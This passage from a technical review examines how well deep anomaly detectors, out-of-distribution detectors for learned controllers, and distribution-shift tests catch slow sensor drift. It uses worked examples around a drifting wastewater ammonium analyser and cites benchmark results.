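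The standard test files also contain each fault at only one size, so they can't show how large a fault must be for a detector to catch it. In *LEAP*, predicting hidden parts of the window scored almost 1.0 on a series with large bursts, but 0.15 on server measurements with brief, small anomalies. Adding the detector's other scores raised the 0.15 to only 0.27. The two series come from different systems, so this isn't a controlled test of fault size.

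### How short windows and normalisation hide drift

A slow drift adds little error within the window that a typical deep detector reads. LEAP's longest window is 384 samples, or four days at one ammonium reading every 15 minutes. The analyser's error grows by only 0.4 mg/L in that time.

As with CVDA, forecasting from recent readings makes the change smaller still, because those readings already contain almost the same drift error, which grows by only about 0.001 mg/L between readings 15 minutes apart. A network that pulls its forecasts towards the training mean would leave more of the drift in the prediction error, but also more of the water's ordinary variation.

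Many networks also normalise each window separately:

normalised reading = (reading − window mean)/window standard deviation

Normalizing each window separately lets one model handle signals with different units and levels, which is especially useful for a pretrained model. But subtracting the window's mean also removes any constant error. For a steady drift, only the slope within the window remains, so a window from day 300 contains no more evidence of the drift than one from day 10, although the error is thirty times larger.

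The table gives the chance of detecting different drifts in the ammonium residual on day 30. It assumes one independent reading a day, a 1% false-alarm rate, and the best test for a downward drift. For the normalised windows, it includes only the loss of detection power from subtracting the mean.

| Drift rate | Error on day 30 | 7-day window | 7-day window, normalised | 30-day window | 30-day window, normalised |
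| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 mg/L a day | 0.3 mg/L | 3% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.1 mg/L a day | 3 mg/L | 99% | 2% | Over 99% | 76% |
| 0.5 mg/L a day | 15 mg/L | 100% | 26% | 100% | 100% |

The figures without normalisation are based on the average of the residuals in the window. For a drift of 0.1 mg/L a day, normalising a seven-day window lowers the chance of detection from 99% to 2%. A 30-day window recovers much of the loss because the slope is easier to detect over a longer period. Mittag and colleagues likewise note that detectors using features such as means and slopes can suit gradual drift, but depend on the window length.

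To avoid this loss, LEAP scales every reading by the mean and standard deviation of the training data. It also computes a separate score from each window's mean and spread. On one series of spacecraft measurements, this score reached 0.88, while the prediction error alone reached 0.09. The anomalies in that series were sudden changes of state, so the result shows that keeping the signal's level helps but doesn't test slow drift.

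A variant of PaAno that restores information about the signal's size raised the score on single signals from 0.52 to 0.58, but slightly lowered it on data with several signals.

### When the sensors have a nonlinear relationship

The case for deep detectors is stronger when one sensor's reading depends on the others in a complicated way. Suppose the second signal in the ammonium example grew by a factor of 2.7 for every 5 mg/L increase in ammonium and had no noise of its own. A straight-line model could predict the analyser's reading only to within a standard deviation of about 3.3 mg/L. A model that learned the curve would reduce that error to the instrument noise of 0.5 mg/L.

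The 3 mg/L drift would then be a shift of 0.9 standard deviations for the straight-line model and 6 for the curved one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best single-reading test for a downward drift would catch it 8% of the time with the first model and almost always with the second.

In this example, an engineer could get the same benefit by taking the logarithm of the second signal and keeping the linear model. A neural network is more useful when many sensors interact and nobody knows the right formula. It still needs enough normal data to learn the relationship across the plant's operating range.

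Benchmarks give some support for using more flexible models on data with several signals. In LEAP's reruns on such data, USAD scored 0.40 and PCA 0.27. Liu and Paparrizos also conclude that complex data of this kind often need more flexible models than statistical methods provide. On Tennessee Eastman fault 20, whose cause is unknown, the autoencoder with built-in PCA detected 91% of faulty samples and kernel PCA detected 80%, both with false alarm rates below 1%. Kernel PCA is also nonlinear, so the gain came from learning a better nonlinear model.

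A CUSUM on the residuals would also benefit, provided the network doesn't use the analyser's reading as an input when estimating that reading. By the delay formula for a steady drift, the alarm in this example would come after about 10 days with the curved model, compared with 34 days with the straight-line model.

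## How do detectors attached to learned controllers perform in tests?

In simulated tests, detectors attached to learned controllers easily recognise noisy or missing readings but do much worse on faults that develop gradually. In one benchmark, the detector that best separated gradual drift from normal operation usually raised no alarm before the test run ended. The drift in that benchmark was in the behaviour of the controlled system, not in a sensor.

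### How feedback hides a faulty reading

A controller's actions affect its next inputs, so feedback can hide a sensor fault by keeping the false reading at its setpoint while the real quantity moves. In *Fault Tolerant Control of Automotive Air Conditioning Systems using a GIMC Structure* (2017), a simulated pressure sensor in a car's air conditioning developed an error of 5 kPa. The measured pressure stayed at its target while the true pressure moved by 5 kPa, so the fault was visible instead in the compressor's speed, which rose by 50 rpm. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same problem with the current in a device that splits water with electricity.

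Suppose the ammonium analyser were inside an aerated tank, and the controller adjusted the air flow until the readings averaged 5 mg/L. If the analyser drifted until it read 3 mg/L too low, the true level would average 8 mg/L, but the readings would look the same as before the drift. A novelty detector that used only those readings would flag 1% of them, the same as its false alarm rate.

Many detectors for learned controllers use a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Because it takes the air flow into account, such a model can detect an error that feedback has hidden, but only part of the error reaches its residual. Suppose the true ammonium level c follows

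cₜ₊₁ = a·cₜ + (1 − a)·f(uₜ)

Here uₜ is the air flow, f(uₜ) is the level at which ammonium would settle if the air flow stayed the same, and a is the share of the distance to that level that remains after one step. If the analyser has a constant error d, each reading is c + d, and the model's prediction misses the next reading by

(1 − a)·d

With a = 0.95, an error of 3 mg/L changes the residual by only 0.15 mg/L. The analyser's noise alone gives this residual a standard deviation of 0.69 mg/L. Predicting 60 steps ahead would leave 95% of the error in the residual, but the model would need the air flow and the incoming load for all 60 steps.

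### The first benchmarks

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested detectors on reinforcement-learning controllers, changing the physical parameters of some simulated tasks and corrupting the observations in others. Haider and colleagues (2023) introduced PEDM, a detector based on a probabilistic ensemble of dynamics models. They counted severe changes to the task itself as out-of-distribution, but not changes that affect only what the controller observes.

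Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) objected in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that a deployed controller can face both kinds of change at once. Their detector, DEXTER, computes statistics of each signal over short windows, then scores how easily random splits of the data isolate a window from the others.

PEDM trains several networks, each of which outputs a bell curve for the next state. It draws sample predictions from all of them and uses the smallest squared distance between a sample and the state that actually follows:

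score = min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖²

This score compares the sampled predictions with what happened next, and a transition gets a low score if any sample comes close to it. Ensemble disagreement, by contrast, does not reflect an input error that all the networks share.

### OOD-RL-Bench

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine injected faults. The controller is a trained policy for LunarLander, a simulated craft with four engine commands and eight state values, such as height, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and tested each fault on 20 more. Each run lasts 500 steps, and the fault starts at step 166, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

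The table shows six of the faults. Delays are average numbers of steps, and a run with no alarm counts as 334.

| Fault | Detector with the highest AUROC | AUROC | Its delay | Shortest delay of any detector (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.999) |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 | 0 (0.981) |
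| Readings several steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 | 73 (0.533) |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 | 32 (0.889) |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 | 81 (0.799) |
| Dynamics altered only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 | 146 (0.470) |

The detectors recognised noise and sudden shifts almost perfectly, but these faults were large. The sudden shift can move every reading by up to two standard deviations at once and also makes the readings more variable. By contrast, the error on day 30 of the ammonium example is 0.6 standard deviations in only one reading.

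Delayed readings were much harder to detect because each is a correct reading from a few steps earlier. PEDM did best because it could compare the reading with the latest action. Even so, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the delayed readings would also flag 85% of normal ones. For gradual drift, the false alarm rate at the same detection rate is 49%.

The sensor-fault tests leave out the feedback effect. Mittag and colleagues added noise, shifts and delays to recordings of normal runs, so the policy never received or responded to the faulty readings. They applied only the engine and dynamics faults while the policy was running.

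Here too, detection depends on the size of the fault. In a separate test, the researchers suddenly made every change in the lander's state too large. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when the changes were 15% too large, 0.83 at 60% and 0.93 at 120%. At 15%, catching 95% of the faulty steps would mean flagging 70% of normal ones.

### Comparing scores at the same time step

A detector's score can rise during a run even without a fault. For example, a craft's motion is often harder to predict near touchdown, so a dynamics model makes larger errors late in the run. If researchers compare scores from after a fault began with earlier scores from the same run, they can mistake this rise for detection.

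Matched-time comparison avoids the problem by pairing each faulty run with a normal run that has the same random seed. It compares the two runs' scores at the same step, such as step 300. When the fault affects the controller's behaviour, the runs diverge, so the comparison includes the consequences of the fault as well as the fault itself.

Matching times can lower a detector's score substantially. One of the eight detectors, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 with the ordinary comparison and 0.54 with matched times. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.94 to 0.87.

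A similar bias could affect a test at the wastewater plant. Suppose ammonium averages 2.5 mg/L more in winter, and someone tests a detector on a fault that starts in December. A detector that gives higher anomaly scores to higher readings would have an AUROC of 0.64 even if the fault had no effect. A matched comparison would require data from the same winter without the fault, which a simulator can provide.

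### Why good ranking can come with late alarms

PEDM had the highest AUROC on gradual drift, but it took an average of 326 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. The delay was due to its alarm threshold, which does not affect AUROC. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data, but used a high percentile for most of the other detectors.

If normal and faulty scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.869 means that faulty scores average 1.59 standard deviations higher. A threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores then catches 48% of faulty samples. A threshold at the highest of 3,000 normal scores, typically about 3.5 standard deviations above the normal mean, catches only about 3%. Real systems can also produce a few very large prediction errors in normal operation, which would raise the second threshold further.

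The fastest detector on gradual drift, which uses statistics of short windows, raised its first alarm 81 steps after the fault began. This figure counts any alarm, whatever caused it. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 97 steps in these runs. A short delay is therefore weak evidence of detection unless the false alarm rate is very low.

CUSUM had the shortest delay (146 steps) for the fault that occurs only when the main engine fires, but its AUROC was 0.470. Its scores were slightly lower with the fault than without it, so many of its early alarms were probably false.

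### The follow-up in six environments

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) later extended the benchmark to fifteen detectors and six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each, in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They also repeated the test on normal runs, labelling the later part of each run as faulty although nothing had happened. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and CUSUM, falsely detected a fault, so all the main results use matched-time comparison.

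Mittag and colleagues' new detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one. It compares how well the two models fit each transition, measures how far that comparison is from its normal value at the same step of a run, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. On the four faults that the researchers could test in every environment, ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. But a simpler version without the backward model did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so the researchers recommend that one.

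Averaging over a longer window was more useful. In tests of medium-sized faults, increasing the window from one step to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but also raised the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The faults were noise, missing readings, sudden shifts and stuck actuators. Averaging should also help with gradual drift because it cancels noise, but the researchers didn't measure that gain separately.

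Gradual drift could be tested in only three of the six environments, because strong drift made the other three simulations numerically unstable. In the table, Acrobot is a two-part pendulum that the controller must swing upwards, and Breakout is a simple video game. Each AUROC is an average over five fault sizes.

| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEDM | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
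| ACTI without action data | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| DEXTER | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Time-series features | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| CUSUM | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

PEDM scored 0.73 on LunarLander, down from 0.87 in the first benchmark, probably in part because the new average includes smaller faults. Its advantage disappeared on Breakout, where simple statistics of short windows worked best. The Mahalanobis distance, the autoencoder and ensemble disagreement scored close to chance on LunarLander and Acrobot.

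CUSUM is designed to detect lasting shifts, but it did badly here and averaged 0.495 over all nine faults in the first benchmark. In the follow-up, it adds up each state value's deviation from its overall average in normal runs. A lander's height and speed change a lot during any run, so these sums can grow without a fault. A CUSUM on the raw ammonium reading has the same weakness. The result therefore isn't evidence against using CUSUM on a residual after a good model has removed the ordinary changes.

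The follow-up also set nearly all alarm thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores. PEDM's delay averaged 12.5 steps on the four shared faults, compared with at least 115 steps on every fault in the first benchmark. The lower threshold is a likely reason, but it also causes false alarms on 5% of normal steps, or about 25 in a 500-step run. Random alarms at that rate would come every 20 steps on average, so the 12.5-step delay is weaker evidence of fast detection than it appears.

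### Drift in the dynamics and drift in a sensor

The "gradual drift" in both benchmarks is a change in the dynamics, not in a sensor. This suits a detector such as PEDM because a change in the dynamics affects every prediction directly, whereas a constant sensor error largely cancels between one reading and the next, as the (1 − a)·d formula shows.

The drift also grows for only 200 steps in LunarLander and Acrobot, and 400 in Breakout, rather than over months. If a wastewater controller acted every 15 minutes, 200 steps would take about two days, during which the analyser's error would grow by only 0.2 mg/L.

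### Controllers that adapt to a faulty sensor

Some controllers tested in 2026 try to recover from a bad sensor instead of only raising an alarm. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* simulates a system with two state variables whose sensors gradually develop scaling errors. The readings drift towards 35% too high for one variable and 25% too high for the other, with some mixing between them. About 86% of the change happens within 160 steps.

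The controller predicts each measurement from its estimate of the state and its own last action. It calculates a "surprise" score, −log p, where p is the probability density the model gave to the actual measurement. High surprise makes the controller update its model, including the part that converts states into measurements. The controller had to make one variable follow a wave, and this continual movement made the wrong scale easier to detect than it would be in a process held at one setpoint.

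Recovery depends on attributing the mismatch to the sensor. In a simple linear system, readings that are 35% too high produce the same data as actions that are 35% too strong. The simulations changed either the sensors or the dynamics, never both, so they don't show how well the controller would separate the two. The paper also doesn't give a false alarm rate for the surprise score.

The ensemble in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, whose networks each receive only some of the measurements, recovers by relying on those that don't use the faulty sensor. Each network outputs an action with a variance. The controller combines these outputs and, after every step, trains each network towards the combined action. For two networks with outputs μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the combined output is

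μ₁ + k(μ₂ − μ₁), where k = σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The network with the smaller variance therefore has more influence.

In one test, the researchers suddenly added a constant error to a joint-angle reading on a simulated four-legged robot, which then could no longer walk. Ensembles whose networks had each seen about 50% or 70% of the measurements returned close to their original performance over 100 episodes of further training, but did not recover without it.

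This method works if a bad reading makes the affected networks less confident, but a bad reading that looks plausible may not. Suppose the true ammonium concentration is 25 mg/L. One network uses the drifted analyser and estimates 22 ± 0.5 mg/L, while another uses the second signal and estimates 25 ± 1.56 mg/L. The combined estimate is 22.3 mg/L. Further training would then pull the second network towards the wrong answer and remove the disagreement that could have revealed the fault.

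### Tests on industrial processes

No published test seems to combine a learned controller, an industrial process, a slowly drifting sensor and a detector, though related studies cover parts of the problem. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) tested how a learned model of a wastewater plant handles missing data. Hiding the last 60 ammonium readings raised the model's ammonium error by 2.2%, and hiding four kinds of measurement for 360 steps raised it by 6.3%. Unlike a missing reading, which software can recognise immediately, a drifted reading enters the model as if it were correct.

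*Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) includes a scenario in which a learned controller for underground carbon storage loses control of one injection well. The software is given the identity of the failed well and holds that well's injection at the minimum rate, so this scenario doesn't test detection either.

The closest match is the smart-building study *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, which simulates drifting carbon dioxide sensors for 30 days. Its controllers use a fixed rule that increases ventilation when the reading reaches 1,000 ppm. One version also ignores readings outside 380–5,000 ppm and jumps of more than 800 ppm. At the normal drift level, 2.60% of decisions were wrong with this check, compared with 2.59% without it. Slow drift doesn't cause such jumps, and the readings usually stay within the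 permitted range. Taking the median of the last three readings raised the share of wrong decisions to 6.3% because it delayed the controller's response.

The simulated drift was also a random walk, with a standard deviation after 30 days of about 33 ppm at the normal level and 260 ppm at the highest level tested. Because the drift was equally likely to go up or down, too much ventilation in some rooms and too little in others could partly cancel in the averages. The paper notes that a lasting bias in one direction may do more damage, and leaves that test for future work. Fouling of the ammonium analyser causes this kind of bias.

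## Do the shift tests used on deployed machine learning catch slow drift?

Shift tests compare many recent readings with a reference set, so they can detect an error too small to show in any single reading. Whether they catch slow drift depends mostly on the reference set. The evidence grows with the error if the set stays fixed at healthy data, but if the set moves forward in time, the drift can continue for months without triggering an alarm.

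### Comparing a batch with a reference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common batch test for a single signal:

1. Take a reference set of m healthy readings and a batch of n recent ones.
2. For each possible value, find the share of readings at or below it in each set.
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares, called D.
4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a limit. For 1% false alarms, the limit is about 1.63 × √((n + m)/(nm)).

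When the ammonium analyser reads 3 mg/L too low, about 38% of healthy readings and 62% of drifted ones fall below 23.5 mg/L. The two shares differ most at this value, so the true gap is 0.24. With a reference of 365 daily readings and a batch of 30, the test flags a shift only if the measured gap exceeds 0.31, so it will usually miss the error.

Other tests handle many signals at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel function k that measures how similar two readings are:

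MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the batch − 2 × average k between them

The result is close to zero when readings from different sets are as similar as readings from the same set. A classifier test instead trains a model to tell the two sets apart, and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Luys and Verbeke describe one called D3, which scores the classifier by its AUROC, in *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps*. On day 30 of the ammonium drift, even the best possible classifier would have an AUROC of 0.66, so an alarm threshold of 0.7 would be too high to catch the drift, however much data the plant collected.

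### How many readings a test needs

The table shows how many independent readings a batch needs if the error stays at 3 mg/L, with 1% false alarms and a reference of 365 readings. The residual is again based on the second signal.

| Test | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KS test on ammonium | 55 | 121 |
| Comparison of means on ammonium | 20 | 47 |
| KS test on the residual | 6 | 10 |
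| Comparison of means on the residual | 2 | 5 |

The KS test needs more readings than a comparison of means because it tests for any difference between the distributions, while a comparison of means tests only for a change in the mean, which is what an offset causes. Tests used on images also differ in how much data they need. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, a 2026 comparison of such tests, found that detection generally improved with larger windows, but one test did well even with the smallest.

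In a real drift, the error changes over time. A batch covering the first 30 days has an average error of only 1.55 mg/L, and comparing the batch's mean ammonium with the reference detects this error 17% of the time.

Real readings aren't independent either. Suppose the analyser reports every 15 minutes, and the correlation between readings is 0.99 for neighbours and falls geometrically as they get further apart. A week's 672 readings then give about as precise an estimate of the mean as four independent ones. Collecting the equivalent of 20 independent readings would take about six weeks. Software that treated all 672 as independent when comparing means would raise false alarms on about 84% of healthy weeks.

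Seasonal changes also cause false alarms. If ammonium averages 2.5 mg/L more in winter than in the reference year, a comparison of means flags about half of the winter months in which the sensor is healthy, even if daily readings are independent. A downward sensor drift of 2.5 mg/L in winter would cancel the seasonal rise and make the average look normal.

Jourdan (2024), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, found that the data in the manufacturing applications studied were not independent and identically distributed. The thesis proposes adjusting the reference data before running a shift test. This worked in two studies of milling machines, including one where machine parts had aged between runs. In a third study, at a pigment factory, the data varied so much between production batches that Jourdan used a different monitoring method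 with automatic retraining.

### Betting against a stream of readings

Running a batch test every day gives it a new chance of a false alarm each time. A conformal test martingale instead limits the chance that a false alarm will ever happen. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the readings have changed:

1. Find p, the share of reference readings below the new one. Healthy readings have an average p of 0.5.
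2. Multiply the wealth by 1 + η(p − 0.5). The bet η must be chosen before the new reading arrives.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α.

While the readings are healthy, no bet makes money on average, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. With α = 0.05, the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

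Suppose the gambler always bets η = −1, which makes money when readings fall. An ammonium reading of 22 mg/L has a p of 0.27, so it raises the wealth by 23%. With a constant error of 3 mg/L, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 25 independent readings. With the gradual ramp, it would take about 42 days if the gambler bets from the first day of the drift, and the error would by then be 4.2 mg/L. These figures assume that the gambler knows the direction of the drift and has an exact reference. Practical methods have to estimate η from earlier readings, which takes longer.

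A finite reference set also causes systematic errors in p. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) compensate for this in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* by applying to every bet a penalty that depends on the uncertainty in the reference. With 365 reference readings and their usual settings, the penalty would cancel the expected winnings for any constant ammonium error below about 1.1 mg/L. Using the residual would lower this threshold to about 0.4 mg/L.

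Long periods of normal operation can make this test slower to detect a fault, because small losing bets reduce the wealth before the fault begins. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) simulated a sudden shift of one standard deviation. The median delay of Shaer and colleagues' method rose from 24 readings when the shift came immediately to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal readings. Liu and colleagues' method starts a new gambler at every reading and divides the initial wealth among them. A gambler that starts just after the shift has lost nothing, and the delay grows only logarithmically with the length of the normal period.

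Liu and colleagues also simulated gradual drifts of 0.015 to 0.05 standard deviations per reading, a range that includes the raw ammonium drift of 0.02 a day. After the longest normal period, their method detected the simulated jumps and drifts 2.0 to 4.2 times faster than Shaer and colleagues' method. But their proof covers only a sudden change to a new fixed distribution, and it assumes independent readings. A CUSUM avoids the extra delay after a long normal period because it limits how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

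Whether a test detects a fault also depends on what its score measures. Shaer and colleagues' bets depend on the average of p, which stays at 0.5 if the analyser sticks at its normal median. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) adds a bet on how far readings lie from the reference median, which could detect a stuck value. Kuang and Xia also prove that the size of the reference set limits how often any test can detect a shift if its false alarm guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of healthy data.

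### References that absorb the drift

The ammonium error grows by 0.7 mg/L a week, so a monitor that compares each week with the previous one measures the same small difference every time, however large the total error becomes. The table gives the chance of an alarm each week for a test that compares means, has a 1% false alarm rate and uses one independent reading a day.

| Week of drift | Average error | Ammonium, fixed reference | Ammonium, previous week | Residual, fixed reference | Residual, previous week |
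| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 mg/L | 2% | 1.3% | 23% | 4% |
| 4 | 2.5 mg/L | 10% | 1.3% | 95% | 4% |
| 8 | 5.3 mg/L | 58% | 1.3% | Over 99% | 4% |
| 12 | 8.1 mg/L | 95% | 1.3% | Over 99% | 4% |

By week 12, comparing ammonium readings with a fixed reference makes the drift obvious, but comparing them with the previous week's readings triggers an alarm only slightly more often than it would on a healthy analyser.

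A growing reference set has a milder version of this problem. Standard conformal test martingales add each new reading to the reference set, so drifted readings gradually come to count as normal. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows the effect by splitting p into the contributions of readings from before and after the change. If the plant had 60 healthy readings before a constant error of 3 mg/L began, drifted readings would at first have an average p of 0.34. After 60 more days, half of the reference set would be drifted readings and the average p would be 0.42, about half as far from 0.5. Shaer and colleagues therefore keep the reference set fixed, and their tests detected both sudden and gradual shifts faster than the standard method.

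D3 can discard the evidence of drift even after a correct alarm. As Luys and Verbeke describe, it then empties its reference window and fills it with current data. Unless someone repairs the sensor, D3 will compare later readings with faulty ones.

Engineers have good reasons to update a reference. Li, Yue and colleagues explain in *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring* that processes often change slowly in normal operation, which makes a fixed PCA model raise false alarms. Their recursive PCA keeps updating the correlations between measurements as new data arrive. Sensor drift is also slow, so the updates can absorb it.

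Wang, Kruger and Irwin (2005), in *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA*, reduce this problem by testing new data against a model from N steps earlier. Suppose a PCA model of the ammonium pair updates its means from the previous 30 days but keeps everything else fixed. The reference then lags the drift by 1.55 mg/L, and SPE flags about 5% of readings no matter how long the drift lasts. Using a model from 30 days earlier increases the lag to 4.55 mg/L and the share flagged to about 60%. But the older model also removes less of the ordinary slow change from the data, so it brings back some of the false alarms that updating was meant to prevent.

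Retraining a learned controller can have the same effect. If its process model learns from recent drifted data, it treats the offset as normal and its residuals shrink. Retraining can still improve control if the training data include correct outcomes, because the model can learn that a reading of 22 mg/L now requires as much air as a reading of 25 mg/L used to. However, cleaning the analyser would make the retrained model wrong.

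### Harmful and harmless shifts

An input test detects a change in the readings, which does not show that the controller has become worse. If ammonium in the water really fell by 3 mg/L, the readings would look the same as on day 30 of the drift. The policy would respond correctly to the real fall, but with the drifting sensor it would supply too little air.

In machine learning, covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone, and concept shift is a change in the correct answer for a given input. Sensor drift usually changes both, because the readings fall and a given reading corresponds to a different true value. If feedback control holds the drifting readings at their setpoint, the concept shift may be all that remains, and a test on those readings can't detect it.

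*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested whether a shift detector's alarms match losses in accuracy, using models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. When the researchers changed the relationship between inputs and correct answers but left the inputs alone, accuracy fell sharply and the detector did no better than with no shift. When they changed how common each class was, accuracy barely moved, but the detector often raised an alarm.

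Risk monitoring avoids this problem by tracking the model's actual errors, which requires knowing the correct outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) proposed such a method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* after finding that conformal martingales often missed harmful shifts. In one set of 50 runs, the shift reduced accuracy by more than 10%, but the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of the runs.

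At a wastewater plant, true outcomes might come from laboratory samples that arrive days later. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a small number of true outcomes and supplements them with predicted ones. The method raises an alarm when there is enough statistical evidence that the error has risen by more than a set tolerance.

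The true outcomes have to come from an independent measurement, because a controller evaluated on the drifting analyser's readings would look perfect as long as it kept those readings at their setpoint.

### Detecting harm without true outcomes

Methods that detect harmful shifts without outcome data rely on assumptions instead. A 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues, summarised in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. If the second model had learned from healthy data that the controller performs well at 22 mg/L, it would predict a small error on day 30.

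*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor designed to flag shifts that make a model worse and ignore other shifts. Its guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about how the data change. No such monitor can cover every case, because two faults can produce identical inputs but require different actions.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts a conformal martingale to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful ones. This should reduce unnecessary alarms, but slow drift is mild for its first few weeks, so adapting to it could delay detection.

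*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reproduces the observed shift on old data with known outcomes and measures how the model performs. For the analyser, an engineer could subtract 3 mg/L from old readings and compare the policy's actions with the actions the true values required. To reproduce a real fall in ammonium, the engineer would instead select more of the old days when levels were low. The two tests lead to opposite conclusions about harm, so the engineer needs to know whether the population or the measurement has changed. In experiments with simulated data faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates of current performance and of the benefit of a repair.

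### Harm depends on the model's slope

The same drift can ruin one model and barely affect another. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, derives a limit on how much a fixed model's average loss r can vary over a deployment of length T:

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(Xₜ)Ẋₜ‖² dt

Ẋₜ is the speed and direction in which the inputs move, and J is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. Their product is how fast the output changes. The constant β limits how strongly the loss responds to that change.

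Suppose the policy's output changes by b for each 1 mg/L change in the ammonium reading, and only the drift changes that reading. Over 30 days at 0.1 mg/L a day, the bound limits the standard deviation of the loss to 0.95βb. If the loss rose steadily at the maximum rate, its standard deviation would be 0.87βb, so the bound is fairly tight. If the policy ignored the drifting sensor, b would be zero and the drift would do no harm.

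In a real plant, though, Ẋₜ includes ordinary day-to-day changes in the water as well as drift. These changes would make the bound about 70 times looser. The bound also limits how much the loss varies, not how high it is, so a controller that performed equally badly every day would have a loss variance of zero.

The formula assumes that the loss changes only through the model's output. Landers adds a term for cases where the correct answer becomes more or less predictable as the inputs change. In a simulation of such cases, the bound without this term failed in all 400 runs, while the bound with it held. Neither version covers concept shift, so neither strictly applies to a sensor whose readings change meaning, although Landers tests the resulting training method on sensor drift.

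### The gas-sensor experiment

The training method adds a penalty for steep slopes in the directions where drift is likely:

training loss + λ·E‖J(X)V‖²

V holds the expected drift directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Landers tested it on a public dataset from 16 metal-oxide gas sensors, recorded in ten batches over three years. A neural network had to identify one of five gases from 128 inputs, eight features from each sensor.

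Landers trained the network on batches 1–2, chose the settings using batches 3–5, and then ran the network unchanged on the 8,523 samples in batches 6–10. To find the drift directions, Landers removed the estimated effects of gas type and concentration from batches 1–5, then used the four differences between the averages of consecutive batches.

The table shows averages over ten training runs. Cross-entropy penalises confident wrong answers, and giving all five gases equal probability would score 1.61. Volatility is the variance of cross-entropy between batches.

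| Training | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 57.6% | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Penalty on drift directions only | 68.0% | 1.24 | 0.34 |
| Equal penalty on all directions | 50.3% | 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Strong on drift directions, very weak on others | 66.0% | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Strong on drift directions, moderate on others | 60.0% | 0.97 | 0.04 |

After the sensors drifted, the standard network still identified more than half of the samples correctly, but its confidence was so badly misplaced that its probabilities were worse than assigning equal chances to every gas. Penalising the drift directions raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Penalising random directions instead gave an average accuracy of 57.4% across ten sets, no better than standard training. This is good evidence that the early batches contained useful information about later drift.

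Finding those directions required calibration data with known gases and concentrations. The mix of concentrations also changed between batches, so sensor ageing may not explain all the variation in the results. Accuracy was also uneven. The network identified only 7.3% of acetaldehyde samples with the very weak penalty on other directions, compared with 37.2% with the moderate penalty.

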